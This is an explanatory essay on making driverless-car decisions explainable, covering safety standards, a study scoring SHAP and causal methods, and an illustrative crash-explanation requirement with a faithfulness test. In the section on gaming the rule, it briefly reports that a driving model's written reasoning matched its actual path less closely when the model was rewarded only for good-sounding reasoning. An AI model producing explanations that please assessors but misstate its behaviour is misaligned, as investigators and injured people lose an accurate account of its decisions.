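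A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a carmaker could comply by printing a manual. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and that companies should list the level they reach for each group. They also admit some of the higher levels need techniques that weren't ready in 2021, particularly for systems that learn. IEEE intends the standard as an "umbrella" under which others could write a standard for vehicles, which could also test whether the reasons given are true.

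### Standards for safety evidence

Four other documents deal with the evidence that a car is safe. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

- ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic parts malfunction, such as a dead brake controller.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that copes badly with half-hidden people.
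- ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to AI.
- UL 4600 takes a safety case approach to autonomous products, and to self-driving cars in particular, as Omeiza and Kunze summarise it.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in the safety-related systems of ordinary production vehicles. It focuses on machine learning but, according to ISO, doesn't detail specific methods such as deep neural networks. It has been due for revision since February 2026.

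In ISO/PAS 8800, an AI failure begins when a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness. This leads to an error in the AI, which can spread through the rest of the system. In the pedestrian example, the triggering condition might be a person half hidden by a van, and the weakness might be that the network was trained on too few examples of such people. The error would be two cycles without a response, and the result would be late braking. ISO/PAS 8800 tells companies to look for the errors, faults and weaknesses in such chains when they analyse safety.

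A company does most of this work for an authority or assessor before it sells the car. None of these documents gives an injured pedestrian an explanation of one decision. But they do imply that some kinds of evidence are better than others, and a group at NVIDIA has tried to work out which explanation methods can supply the better kinds.

### Matching methods to the evidence

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safety engineer who follows ISO/PAS 8800 needs a chain of causes and effects. SHAP, which the paper calls the most recommended method for automated driving, produces a ranked list of inputs instead, and improving the ranking won't turn it into a chain.

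One set of 19 criteria, derived from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS (the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning), covers the evidence a company needs at seven stages of a system's life. Four criteria concern the identification of hazards, two the safety requirements, three the data, one the development of the model, two its verification, three monitoring on the road and four the investigation of incidents. For incidents, the evidence should locate the fault, separate the root cause from its symptoms, show whether the trigger was already known, and help the company update its safety case.

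They then scored six classes of method. Earlier sections covered four of them: SHAP, Grad-CAM heat maps, counterfactual explanations and written reasoning traces. The other two are causal. A structural causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and equations that calculate what happens if someone changes a variable. Causal tracing follows an effect back to its causes.

A method gets 2 points if its type of output satisfies a criterion, 1 if it does so partly and 0 if it fails. For each stage, the researchers compared the best causal method with the best of the others:

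gap = (best causal score − best other score) / highest possible score

Hazard identification has four criteria, so the highest possible score is 8. The structural causal model scored 8 and the next best method, counterfactual explanations, scored 3. The gap is 5 points, or 62.5% of the maximum. It was 50% for both incident investigation and data management, and zero or negative for the other four stages. Priyadershi and colleagues treat a gap of 30% or more as a sign that a stage needs causal methods. Hazard identification, incident investigation and data management all stayed above that threshold when any single score was lowered by one point.

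The table gives the results for all 19 criteria. The last column adds up the points, out of a possible 38.

| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanations | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Reasoning traces | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

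These scores depend heavily on how the researchers read the standards. Where a standard calls for causal evidence, they take it to mean evidence about interventions and counterfactuals, the upper two levels of Pearl's hierarchy. An engineer might take it to mean a well-reasoned account, and Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. One criterion requires a directed path from cause to effect, which a structural causal model contains by definition. The researchers did the scoring themselves, but they plan to have outsiders repeat it and promise to downgrade any verdict the outsiders contest. All the researchers work for NVIDIA, although the causal methods that scored higher aren't NVIDIA products.

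Most importantly, the scores measure the type of output, not its correctness, so a causal diagram would get full marks for including arrows even if they all pointed the wrong way.

### What happened when they tried it

A pilot study shows how much that matters. Priyadershi and colleagues used one NVIDIA vision-language-action model and 1,996 recorded driving clips. They altered the images with extra brightness, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain or blocked sensors, at several strengths. This gave 79,840 cases, including the clean clips. They then tested three of the six methods.

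The structural causal model linked only brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the planned path. With a less strict statistical threshold, it also linked fog, but it never linked the other three disturbances. A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed that all seven had an effect.

The simple comparison, between a clip and a disturbed copy of the same clip, is an experiment because the researchers added the disturbances themselves. It provides evidence about interventions without any causal diagram, so their description of it as correlational seems too modest. An authority could therefore ask companies for controlled changes to recorded scenes and leave the choice of causal model to them.

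Diagnosing the disturbance from its effects was much harder. A program that tried was right 30.4% of the time, slightly below the 30.8% it would have scored by always naming the most common answer. Crash investigators face this task, since nobody tells them in advance what disturbed the car.

In one case, as the car approached a stop signal, extra brightness moved its path by 32 m on the researchers' measure. SHAP ranked the brightness eighth among the possible influences, the causal model flagged a symptom instead of the cause, and the written reasoning didn't change. Across a larger set of failures in which the reasoning stayed the same, SHAP placed the true disturbance among its top five influences 52.9% of the time. This makes SHAP useful for listing possible causes, but not for choosing among them.

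The pilot covers one model and one dataset, and a better causal model might get both the type and the content of explanations right. For now, a rule that only required companies to use a causal method would allow explanations of the right type with the wrong content, so the rule has to test the content.

### An illustrative requirement

Habiba and colleagues found that practitioners at Daimler Truck struggled to make explainability requirements measurable. When brainstorming, participants also tended to favor more concrete goals, such as performance, over explainability. A usable requirement therefore needs numerical criteria that a system can fail to meet.

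The requirement below is an illustration. No authority has proposed it, and its numbers are starting points that an authority would have to adjust after trials.

| Field | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Full explanation: the car hits a person. Record only: the car brakes at 6 m/s² or more, or its time to collision with a person falls below 1.5 seconds. |
| Recipient | Crash investigators and the approval authority. The injured person and any occupants get a one-page version. |
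| Deadline | The company saves the data at once, delivers the record within 5 days and the full explanation within 60. |
| Content | Which system controlled the car, when the person first appeared in the sensor data, when braking began, which features of the scene determined the timing, and what the company doesn't know. |
| Faithfulness test | Independent assessors read the explanation and predict the results of 40 altered replays. They must get at least 32 right, and do clearly better than assessors who haven't read it. |
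| Access | Investigators can run the replay themselves. The injured person gets the recording of the collision. The public can read the software version and a summary. |

The table does not require the car to write the explanation. Leue and colleagues point out that the system that gives an explanation can be different from the system it explains. Experiments run on a laboratory computer over 60 days can reveal far more than the car can compute in half a second.

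The faithfulness test works as follows:

1. The company submits its written explanation.
2. The authority alters the recorded scene in many ways that the company hasn't seen. It might remove the pedestrian, show more of her body, darken the street or switch off the brake lights ahead.
3. It runs the car's network on each version. It then picks 20 in which the start of braking moves by at least one cycle, or the car no longer brakes, and 20 in which the timing stays the same.
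4. Assessors who haven't seen the results use the explanation to predict which versions belong to which group.

An assessor who tossed a coin for each of the 40 versions would get 32 or more right about once in 11,000 attempts. The even split between changed and unchanged timing matters because most alterations may have no effect. If the timing stayed the same in 36 of the versions, an assessor could score 90% by always predicting no change.

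The assessors have to make the predictions because the company could run its own network on the altered scenes and report the results, which would not test its explanation. The second group of assessors is there because common sense alone can predict some results, such as that a car is less likely to brake if there is no pedestrian. OCTET used a similar comparison to test whether counterfactual scenes helped volunteers notice a planted flaw.

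The authority could also check a company's explanation methods before a crash. Omeiza and Kunze list data staining as one way to assess faithfulness. Engineers plant a known false cue in the training data, then check whether the explanation reveals it. If it doesn't, the company should have to improve the method before relying on it after a collision.

### The late braking in two cars

Suppose a car brakes two cycles too late and hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. The table shows how fully a modular car and an end-to-end car could meet the requirement for each field.

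| Field | Modular car | End-to-end car |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Yes | Yes for the collision. A near miss needs a separate way to detect people. |
| Recipient | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline | Yes, in most cases | Yes for the record. The full explanation depends on an exact replay. |
| Content | Most of it, except why a perception network produced its output | The record and the influential features of the scene, but few of the steps in between |
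| Faithfulness test | Yes, if the recorder saved what the modules received | Only if the replay matches the original path |
| Access | Yes, if suppliers cooperate | Yes, if suppliers cooperate |

In the modular car, the log might show that the system detected the pedestrian early enough, but that its confidence stayed at 0.7 for two cycles while the planner required 0.8. If the car brakes in time when an engineer reruns the planner with a threshold of 0.7, the threshold determined when the car braked. The company could write: "The planner ignored the pedestrian until the system was 80% confident that she was there." From this sentence, assessors could predict that the car would probably brake earlier if more of her body were visible. The sentence doesn't explain why the perception network's confidence was 0.7, so the company would have to list that as unknown or test the network separately.

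The end-to-end car has no such threshold, so its engineers have to experiment on the whole network. They might find that the car no longer brakes if they erase the pedestrian, that it brakes two cycles earlier if they move the van back to show all of her, and that switching off the brake lights ahead has no effect. The company could then write: "The car braked for the pedestrian, but only once about half of her body was visible. Other traffic didn't affect the timing." Assessors could use this to predict what the car does in many of the altered replays.

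The company with the end-to-end network still couldn't tell whether the network had missed her at first or had detected her and waited. This may not matter much for the repair, since engineers could respond to either by adding more training scenes with half-hidden people and testing the retrained network. A court asking whether the company should have found the weakness earlier would learn more from the company's test records than from the network.

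The company would fail the test if it hadn't stored the network's exact inputs, however good its engineers were. Omeiza and Kunze quote a recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that investigators should be able to query decision-making systems after an incident, and that companies should store the key data. A company has to design the recorder to make this possible years before the crash.

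The authority also needs to decide what happens after a failed test. It might limit the cars to 30 km/h beside parked vehicles until the company can explain the late braking or show that it has fixed it. At that speed, the car would have stopped before reaching her even though it braked late. Banning the whole fleet after one unexplained collision would be too harsh if its record was otherwise good.

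### How companies could game it

The easiest way to get around most transparency rules is to give a vague explanation. For example, "The system responded to a complex traffic situation" is true of nearly every crash. An explanation like this would fail under the illustrative rule because assessors couldn't use it to predict anything.

Companies could also train their models to write explanations that assessors like. NVIDIA's results illustrate the risk, since Alpamayo's text matched its path less closely when the model was rewarded only for good reasoning. An authority should therefore never score an explanation by how sensible it sounds.

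If the authority used the same alterations every time, companies would learn to explain only those. The International Transport Forum recommends continually updating and randomising the scenarios used to test automated vehicles, so that manufacturers can't design for a fixed set. The same precaution would suit altered replays.

The trigger creates a more dangerous incentive. If braking at 6 m/s² triggered paperwork, a company might tune its cars to brake at 5.9. From 50 km/h, that would lengthen the stopping distance from 12.1 m at 8 m/s² to about 16.4 m, which could turn a near miss into a collision. The second condition, a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, makes this tuning less useful, because gentler braking wouldn't stop the car from meeting that condition. But a car that fails to detect someone won't register a near miss, so the authority would need to check a random sample of ordinary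 journeys for people whom the car missed.

Companies might also write "unknown" to avoid admitting an embarrassing truth. The authority could accept that answer only if the company listed the experiments it had tried, and could run a few more itself. The need for these extra experiments is one reason to give investigators the replay and not just its results.

Even an honest explanation that passes the test can mislead readers. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model. A score of 32 out of 40 means eight wrong predictions, and the authority should publish those with the explanation.

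### What it would cost

Storing the data would be fairly cheap. Suppose the car has seven cameras that each produce ten images a second, with 2 million pixels per image and 3 bytes per pixel. A 14-second recording would take up about 6 gigabytes before compression. A network with 10 billion weights takes up about 20 gigabytes, so archiving a new version every month for ten years would need 2.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

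Running the replays wouldn't take long either. Forty versions of a 14-second scene contain 5,600 decisions, which would take a little over nine minutes at a tenth of a second each. At the 8 to 15 seconds per decision that Priyadershi and Frtunikj needed on their research set-up, they would take between half a day and a day.

Skilled people would cost much more than computers. Somebody has to alter each scene consistently across every image and sensor. The authority also needs engineers who can tell whether an altered scene is realistic, and the International Transport Forum warns that such skills are concentrated in private companies.

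Whether the rule is practical could therefore depend on the number of cases. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day and brake hard once every 10,000 km would produce 20 hard stops a day, or 7,300 a year. No authority could examine that many in depth, so the illustrative rule requires only a record for hard stops but a full explanation for collisions with people. The authority could still pick a few hard stops at random for the full test, which might reveal a weakness before anyone was hurt.

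Small companies would find the fixed costs harder to bear than large ones. An authority could reduce these costs by providing shared software for altering scenes, which would also make results from different companies easier to compare.

### Would the rule favour worse drivers?

A modular car can fill in more of the fields, and a planner that follows written rules can fill them in most easily. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes that such systems are well suited to explanation because they base decisions on legal concepts that people understand. A company could respond to the requirement by choosing a planner that is easier to understand but drives less well.

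Suppose an end-to-end network brakes just in time to stop short of the pedestrian, while a readable planner starts braking one cycle later. The car with the readable planner would hit her at about 17 km/h, though it could explain its decision perfectly. The authority shouldn't accept worse driving because a company can explain it. Every car should have to pass the same driving tests before the authority considers how well the company can explain the car's decisions.

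The wording of the rule also affects what companies build. A rule that required a list of detected objects and the planner's scores would exclude many end-to-end cars regardless of how they drove. The illustrative test instead measures whether people can use an explanation to predict how the car responds to changes in the scene. End-to-end cars can pass it too, although their makers have to run more experiments.

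Accepting slightly worse driving at first may be reasonable if the system is readable and engineers can therefore improve it faster. Suppose an opaque fleet causes 10 collisions a year, and a readable one causes 12 in its first year but 10% fewer each year after that. After four years, the readable fleet would have caused about 41 collisions and the opaque one 40. After five, the totals would be about 49 and 50. But if retraining also reduced the opaque fleet's collisions by 10% a year, the readable fleet's total would always be higher.

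Nobody has measured these rates for real fleets, and the experiment would harm the people hit in the first four years. To find out whether readable systems improve faster, an authority could compare how long companies with different designs take to fix a fault after a collision, and how often the same fault comes back. The reports that the illustrative rule requires would supply much of that data.
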